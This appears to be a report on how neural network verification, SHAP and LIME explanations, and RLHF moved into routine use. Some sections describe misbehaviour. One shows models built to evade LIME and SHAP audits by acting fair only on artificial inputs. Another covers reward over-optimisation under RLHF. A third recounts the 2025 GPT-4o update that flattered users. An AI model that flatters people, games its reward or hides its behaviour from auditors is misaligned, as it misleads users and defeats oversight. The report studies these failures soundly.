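Verifiers have become much faster since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026 it included the ACAS Xu properties as 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds each, though it ran on a graphics processor, which the 2017 team did not use.

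Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied a great deal from one kind of network to another:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
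|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image recognition | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
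| VGGNet-16 image recognition | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The totals depend on which questions people submit. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that a simple method could already verify. The traffic sign result is discouraging because no tool proved any network robust on any image tested.

Vibecheck, which placed second, answered 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. AI has therefore reduced the work needed to write verifiers, as well as proofs about ordinary software.

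A verifier can also be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT's result is hard to confirm because VNN-COMP checks counterexamples but does not yet require tools to output proofs that a program like Lean's kernel could check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 in total.

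### Randomized smoothing

Some researchers change the classifier so that robustness is easier to guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label appears with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The answer then stays the same for every input within a distance

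> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The formula treats the network as a black box, so it applies to networks of any size.

The program has to estimate p by sampling, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the program can certify a radius of 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to 0.95.

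Noise also makes images harder to recognise. Jeremy Cohen and two co-authors, who proved this formula in 2019, tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. It was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 for only 49% of them. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in such an image, alters each number by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

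Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel that is 84% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Another network with the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, is 57% accurate, and is provably robust and correct on 35% of images.

It is unclear whether any commercial product uses randomized smoothing. The method protects against image changes too small to see, but a company would have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images and run the network thousands of times per answer.

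### Why the tools have stayed small

Scale is the most obvious explanation. Companies rarely publish the size of their best language models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

But parameter count doesn't fully explain the difficulty. VGGNet-16 is larger than GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, yet nobody has verified the whole of GPT-2 in this way. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps the bounds tight. Language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different words, and the bounds quickly become too loose as they pass through these layers.

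Researchers therefore verify language models in pieces. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for the first two layers of GPT-2. In the second layer, with input changes of only 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of one type of query, compared with 0.2% using CROWN's bounds.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They prove how far a layer can differ from a more readable network used to interpret it. Combining these proofs into one about all of GPT-2 would require each proof to cover every input that the previous layer could pass on. At layer 6, the set of inputs they could handle was about five times too small.

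Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a precisely stated property to prove. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most work had dealt with small pixel changes in images, which are easy to specify. But people who use image recognition usually care about fog, dirt or an unusual camera angle. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, though some of the movements are shifts of only a hundredth of a millimetre.

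Language is harder still, because no formula defines all the sentences that mean the same thing. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses a small classifier that detects, for example, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. The benchmark's makers wrote paraphrases of each question, turned each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

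It could do so for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may also lie outside the box. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

Ordinary software is also hard to specify, but programmers can at least write down what a sorting routine should do. Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful or harmless answer. This obstacle is more basic than scale, because faster hardware won't remove it.

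The last explanation is that few people want to buy such proofs. Two companies, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, paid for the competition's computing in 2026, but the other support that its organisers acknowledge came from public research and defence funders. An engineer might still use a verifier to find mistakes, as Amazon's engineers use TLA+, but a simpler tool can do much of that work. SuperSimple, which is deliberately basic, searches for counterexamples and then briefly attempts a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, or 27% as many. A customer would therefore gain mostly proofs from the better tool, and those are worth paying for only if somebody asks to see them.

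### A test case in aviation

Aviation helps separate these explanations because its networks can be small, its engineers are used to writing specifications, and its regulators ask for evidence. The evidence about code that DO-178C requires is not enough for a neural network, because the code can be correct even when the network has learned the wrong thing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Formal methods are one possible way to show that a model is stable and robust, but EASA does not require them. The railway standards treat formal proof similarly.

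The aerospace company Collins published a report with EASA in 2023 on using formal methods for learning assurance. It also supplied VNN-COMP with three networks that estimate how long a part, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. The tools had to check properties that make sense to an engineer, such as that small errors in the sensor readings should not change the estimate much, and that readings within certain ranges should always give an estimate within an expected range. Seven tools answered all 62 questions about these properties.

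Scale and specification are thus manageable for at least some aircraft networks, but Collins describes its example as a use case for "future avionics systems". Collins said it took part to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and found limited real-world validation and difficulty scaling to large models.

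The lack of a buyer for proofs is the best explanation for these small networks. A regulator's interest creates little demand for proofs until companies want to certify a safety-critical product that contains a network, and even then other evidence may satisfy the regulator. Airbus had a different incentive to adopt unit proof, because it was already paying for tests that the proofs could replace.

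### Certificates for language models

In the June 2026 keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) challenged the view that formal methods are too rigid or unscalable for language models. He presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, and argued that they give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

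A statistical certificate can avoid the problem of scale because it only requires the model's answers. Researchers define a distribution of conversations, for example by listing topics, phrasings and follow-up questions and setting how often each occurs. They draw conversations at random from it and count the harmful answers. If 1,000 independent conversations produce none, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.3% for that distribution.

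This is better than an ordinary benchmark score, because it applies to the whole distribution and includes a measure of uncertainty, but it is much weaker than a proof. In a service with a million such conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 harmful answers daily. An attacker also doesn't choose prompts at random, and may find one that is extremely rare in the distribution or missing from it. Randomized smoothing also uses sampling, but its guarantee covers every input within the radius, including those an attacker would choose.

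Other defenders would prove properties of the network's output and leave the network itself unverified. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues against assuming that people will deploy powerful neural networks directly. A network could instead write a conventional program along with a proof. The software proofs of 2026 make this much more plausible than it was a few years ago.

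Formal verification works best for tasks that a conventional program can do. Nobody knows how to write one that can hold an open-ended conversation, so people use neural networks for that. It is also hard to specify that a program will do no harm outside the computer it runs on. A proof can rule out a buffer overflow in the program itself, but proving that the program's ordinary requests won't trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server would also require a model of that server.

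Neural network verifiers have stalled, judging by the four tests of routine use. People other than their developers do run them, but mainly in competitions and research projects, and there is no clear public case of a company running one by default before releasing a product. Public grants pay for much of their maintenance. Randomized smoothing and statistical certificates have not visibly got further. Statistical certificates have the better prospects, because companies that already test their language models could add one by changing how they choose the test prompts.

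## SHAP, LIME and the legal demand for explanations

Few people have to prove anything about a neural network, but American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. This was easy while they used scorecards, which add up points for income, length of residence and so on. It became harder with machine-learning models that combine many inputs in ways nobody can read off. SHAP and LIME are free software libraries that explain a single prediction by such a model, and data scientists use them well beyond banking. In their general form, neither looks inside the model. They change its inputs, called features, and record how the prediction changes. (Methods that read a language model's activations have a separate history.)

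### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and missed payments, and refuses anyone who scores below 50. Dana has a low income and several missed payments, and she scores 30. Her record can be mixed with that of a typical applicant in four ways:

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 80 |
| Dana's | Typical | 70 |
| Typical | Dana's | 60 |
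| Dana's | Dana's | 30 |

Separately, the two problems cost 10 and 20 points, but together they cost 50. SHAP divides the 50 points using a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, originally meant for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It switches to Dana's features one at a time, in every possible order:

- Income first: income costs 10 points, then missed payments cost 40.
- Missed payments first: they cost 20 points, then income costs 30.

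The averages are 20 points for income and 30 for missed payments. With M features, the share of feature i is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and f(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

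*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The features' shares add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to give that feature more influence. Calculating the shares exactly generally requires considering every subset of features, and 30 features have over a billion subsets. SHAP therefore usually estimates the shares, although it has a fast exact method for models built from decision trees.

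LIME is a year older. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It makes altered copies of a record, runs the model f on each copy z, and looks for a simple linear model g that minimises

> Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. Suppose Dana's own record has weight 1, the two mixed records ½ each, and the typical record ¼. Without the penalty, the best fit attributes 23.3 points to income and 33.3 to missed payments, and predicts a score of 32.2 for Dana instead of 30. Giving her own record more weight relative to the others moves the attributions towards 30 and 40. The user has to choose the weights, and LIME normally draws its copies at random, which is another source of the uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*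 (2019) warns about.

Neither explanation shows Dana how to get the loan. She would score 60 with a typical income or 70 with a typical payment record, so either change would be enough. A counterfactual explanation would show her how to get the loan by giving the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

### What American law asks for

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it, a lender that turns someone down must provide a statement of reasons. The statement must be "specific" and give the "principal reason(s)" (CFPB, 2024).

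The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just state "length of residence". The comment adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The comment requires no particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. A lender may lawfully use either average, even though the main reason can differ. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for the age of their accounts. If all applicants average 45 and 30, income is the main reason, with a gap of 25 points against 20. If those who only just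 passed average 35 and 32, the main reason is the age of the accounts, with a gap of 22 points against 15.

SHAP fits this text well, though the comment doesn't mention it. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. On an ordinary scorecard, SHAP therefore reproduces the comparison with all applicants. The comment also accepts methods with "substantially similar" results, but the meaning of that phrase is unclear for a complex model, which has no fixed number of points for each factor.

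Several documents that applied these duties to AI have since gone:

| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and its official comment | Specific and accurate reasons for a refusal | In force |
| CFPB circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | How that duty applies to complex algorithms and sample forms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | How banks should validate and monitor their models | Replaced in April 2026 |
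| SR 26-2 (2026) | The same subject, with more discretion for banks | Current, but not enforceable |

The circulars explained an existing duty. CFPB (2023) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes them hard to identify. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, but withdrawing them did not change the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern other matters, mainly discrimination. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still give Dana specific reasons.

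Bank supervisors have loosened their position more. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the version from the OCC, which regulates national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring the new text. The text excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The summary in KPMG's *Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" only as an example of what a bank might examine. None of these documents requires SHAP or LIME.

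### Who uses the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty described how their organisations used them. The most common kind of explanation was a score for the importance of each feature, most often calculated using Shapley values.

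The main users were the engineers who built the models, who were the audience in five of the eight deployed uses in the paper's table. Loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in one each. The people affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation.

One company in the study explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before a model launches, risk analysts review its Shapley values to check that it relies on the features a person would use. The company also tried LIME, but its explanations were often unintuitive. It hoped to eventually show explanations to borrowers. Interviewees in finance also mentioned SR 11-7, because their models had to pass an internal audit. In 2019, the law seems to have encouraged the use of these tools more through audits than through letters to rejected applicants.

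Much of the use of explanation tools had nothing to do with law. A company that analysed drivers' faces used a related technique, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction. Its engineers found that their detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. A good overall accuracy score could easily have hidden this mistake. Data scientists who had no explanation tools wanted them for similar reasons, such as finding out why a model failed on certain inputs or which of 60 features they could drop.

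Most of the organisations using the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company. Even these organisations sometimes treated explanations as only a formality for executives.

### What data scientists see in the charts

Engineers may find a tool useful and still misread it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a census dataset and a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Eleven other data scientists examined the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it fits one curve for each feature and adds up the results.

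| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The false ages made predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw the jump, did not know the reason, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

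A survey of 197 people followed. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the true charts, but considered it just as ready for deployment. Across both groups, about two thirds thought it was ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores in a chart of a single prediction, and 55% did not understand them at all. More experienced people read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

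Participants spent about 44 minutes on somebody else's data, and survey respondents could not explore it themselves. An engineer who has worked on a model for months would probably catch more. The study also had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether SHAP made anyone's judgement worse. It does show that people can have an explanation without understanding it.

Later studies support this. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), about three quarters of the participants said that explanations from LIME or SHAP did not tell them enough to judge a new case. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several more studies in which people misused or over-trusted such tools.

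### A biased model that looks fair

A model's owner can also make both tools mislead a careful reader. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. LIME and SHAP base their explanations largely on the altered copies, which often don't resemble real people, so they reported the harmless rule.

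The underlying models used data on criminal defendants, communities and German loan applicants, and decided purely by race or gender. Disguising them with one decoy feature made the decoy replace race or gender as the top-ranked feature in 91% to 100% of test cases for LIME and 84% to 100% for SHAP. SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys, and the models built to fool it matched the original biased decisions only 75% to 91% of the time. Slack and colleagues concluded that such explanations are not enough to establish whether a model discriminates.

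Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). In this case an auditor could run a much simpler check by comparing the decisions for real people in each group. A model that decides purely by race would fail at once, however innocent its explanations looked. Although deciding by race is still illegal, lenders have had less reason to make that comparison since July 2026, when Regulation B dropped the "effects test" for policies that are neutral on paper but harm one group more.

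Deliberate deception is probably rarer than honest misreading. *InstaSHAP* (2025) offers honest users a test, which is to train a GAM on the same data as the complex model. If the GAM is as accurate, SHAP's explanations can generally be trusted. If it is much less accurate, the complex model depends on combinations of features that a single number for each feature cannot describe. Dana's model has such a combination, because her two problems together take more points off her score than the sum of what each takes off alone. A model that only adds up points is off by at least 5 on average across the four scores.

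If a generalized additive model (GAM) is just as accurate, the lender could use it instead. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the GAM was right 90.7% of the time, against 90.4% for the model that SHAP explained, and people read the GAM's charts more accurately. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models like this, which need no separate explanation. Such models are far less accurate on images and text, so they aren't an option there.

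### Why they spread

The law explains only part of the adoption. Lenders had been giving reasons for decades before SHAP existed, and engineers working on content moderation or face analysis had no comparable duty. The tools are also free, work with almost any model, and fit into the Python code that data scientists already write. In Rogers's terms, they are compatible with existing practice and easy to try.

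Popularity also helped, because people took a tool's adoption as evidence that it worked. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Rogers, by contrast, treated visible results as a reason for adoption.

SHAP also spread quickly. Its paper appeared in 2017, and two years later Shapley values were the leading method in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. That is much faster than would be expected from Redwine and Riddle's figures. However, Lundberg and Lee built on three earlier methods that used Shapley values, and the interviews covered only a small part of the profession.

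SHAP is now routine in at least part of credit-risk modelling. Analysts who did not build the tool review its output before a model launches, an odd result can send the model back, and companies that sell explanations have a reason to keep the software working. Elsewhere SHAP is only partly routine, because engineers choose when to run it. LIME is also only partly routine, and the evidence that it is used by default is weaker.

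None of the four tests checks whether the explanations are right. Debugging offers some protection, because an engineer who follows a misleading explanation will often find that the fix doesn't work. A rejected applicant can't check an explanation this way, and a lender that needs only an acceptable list of reasons has little incentive to pay for a more accurate one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recommends starting from a concrete question, such as whether a model relies on a spurious correlation, and testing whether the tool helps to answer it. The supervisors plan to consult on banks' use of AI, so they could ask for such tests. Their retreat from the 2011 guidance will show how much banks' use of SHAP depended on that guidance.

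## Training language models from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, whereas SHAP and LIME explain a model without changing it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of RLHF in 2017, partly out of concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT.

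### Comparisons, scores and a penalty

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, since the text that follows a question on a web page may just be another question. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then apply RLHF in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
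2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

To connect scores with choices, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

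> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise. Answer A is that the yeast may have been too old, and answer B is to buy bread instead. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If more than 73% do, training widens the gap between the scores. The prediction depends only on this gap, as it does with Elo ratings in chess.

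The penalty in the third step compares the model with its earlier self:

> reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the model gave this answer before the third step, p_new is the probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. A strange answer that has become a million times as likely loses 1.4 points, which would cancel almost all of A's score.

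The reward model needs this protection because it has learned only from the kinds of answers people compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested weaker penalties. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

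### From backflips to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, not language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In a driving game, human feedback worked better than training on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But in Qbert, the program never got past the first level.

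Christiano and colleagues also trained a robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The main result was that the method needed so little human feedback, which had looked far too expensive for this kind of training. For one Atari game, five hours of feedback at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

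Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and released a set of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the people who posted 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between two larger models.

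In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF, the default for customers who used its models through their own software. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples of what to do. Most of the test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which might have favoured InstructGPT, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

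ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same method, adding conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant.

### What has joined it by 2026

Those results are now history, and developers have found other sources of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describe the main ones:

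| Method | Where the training signal comes from | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to people's comparisons | Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect |
| AI feedback | A language model compares the answers, sometimes using written principles | The judge can be wrong |
| Direct preference optimisation | The comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model | It still needs comparisons |
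| Verifiable rewards | A program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code | The task must have an answer that a program can check |
| Rubrics | A language model marks the answer against a list of criteria | The reward is only as good as the marking |

Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming, but no program can check advice to someone who has just lost their job. Developers use rubrics to grade responses like this. For a question about why bread didn't rise, a rubric might give two points for naming a likely cause and one for explaining how to test the yeast.

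*RubricHub* (2026) describes human comparisons as the early method for aligning language models, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* still lists RLHF beside the newer methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports as a sign that rubrics and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. Human comparisons are therefore probably less central than they were, but still in use. The third step has lasted better than the first two, because most of these methods still train the model against a score but produce that score in different ways.

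### Who paid before there was a product

The simulated backflip had no market, and the 2020 summaries were expensive to produce. Training the larger model against the reward model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. OpenAI paid for this through teams that had their own researchers and access to its computers. The Reflection team did the summarisation work, and the Alignment team trained InstructGPT. In niche theory, this is called shielding. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A product team would therefore probably not have started the project.

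The researchers also used the time to learn how to work with raters. In an earlier project, raters had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

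Like RATP with the B method, OpenAI was paying for a technique it could use itself. The company already sold access to GPT-3, and its Alignment team trained InstructGPT mostly on prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models.

### Why nobody had to require it

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. No law or regulator had required it. Customers got a model that did what they asked, and it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the supplied text. Unlike with most preventive innovations, users noticed the benefit in the first answer. InstructGPT fits what Smith and colleagues call "fit and conform", because a more helpful model already had a market.

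Training the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. At first the training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and warn that companies might not adopt a technique if the loss is large. They recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step.

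RLHF took about five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, while the fastest technology in Redwine and Riddle's sample took eleven to approach popularization. But Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and his co-authors published in 2012. Counting from then, RLHF took ten years, which makes it weaker evidence against Redwine and Riddle's figures.

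RLHF meets the four tests for routine use. Developers well beyond the original teams use it, and reinforcement learning from several kinds of feedback is a standard stage in updating ChatGPT. The scores determine which answers a model learns to give, and companies pay for raters and computing as part of the cost of making the product.

### Did it make AI safer?

The main complaint against RLHF is that its commercial success brings powerful AI closer. If powerful AI is dangerous, this could do more harm than good, whatever the researchers intended. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends the work, and commenters argued about it at length. One critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic also cited a UBS estimate, reported by Reuters, that ChatGPT had reached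 100 million monthly users within two months.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it mattered more that people could easily access the model and talk to it directly. As evidence, he pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and he considered the difference between them modest.

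That comparison is imperfect because text-davinci-002 had also benefited from human feedback, having learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly. The InstructGPT results support the critic, since people preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time to those of a model of the same size trained only on human-written examples. But this doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a slightly worse chatbot, and neither side had data on that. Christiano roughly guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

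Another commenter argued that the safety researchers had either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures or build anything better. This is a good reply to the claim that they achieved nothing, but it also means that their work on RLHF brought the commercial effects forward.

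### The update that flattered its users

Critics also argue that a model trained to win approval will learn to please people even when it should disagree with them. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost any idea and, in the words of VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), supported "outright delusions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

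OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

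The critics were right that training for approval is risky. People click thumbs-up on answers they like, which may include bad advice. But the episode doesn't show that every kind of human feedback produces flattery, since the reward that had restrained it was part of the same training. OpenAI did not explain what that reward consisted of.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. After this failure, which millions of people could see, the company added sycophancy, a subject of alignment research, to its pre-release tests. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics looked good.

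### What the product left out

Stiennon and colleagues were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge an AI's output, and suggested training other AI systems to help people evaluate it. A company can sell a chatbot without solving that problem, because customers pay for answers that seem good to them. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its training had "no source of truth", and that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

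At one stage of InstructGPT's training, raters also put helpfulness to the user ahead of safety, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about. The model learned to follow instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests.

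The preferences came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and never claimed to have aligned the model with human values in general.

Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he did not expect RLHF to scale. The method relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and they may not be able to once AI systems do work they don't understand. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem only where a program can check the result, and marking against a rubric still depends on the model doing it.

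OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work on the problem and promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. According to TIME's *Jan Leike*, Leike left in May 2024, writing that the team had struggled to get the computing it needed and accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The company disbanded the team but kept using RLHF, which was by then part of how it made its products.

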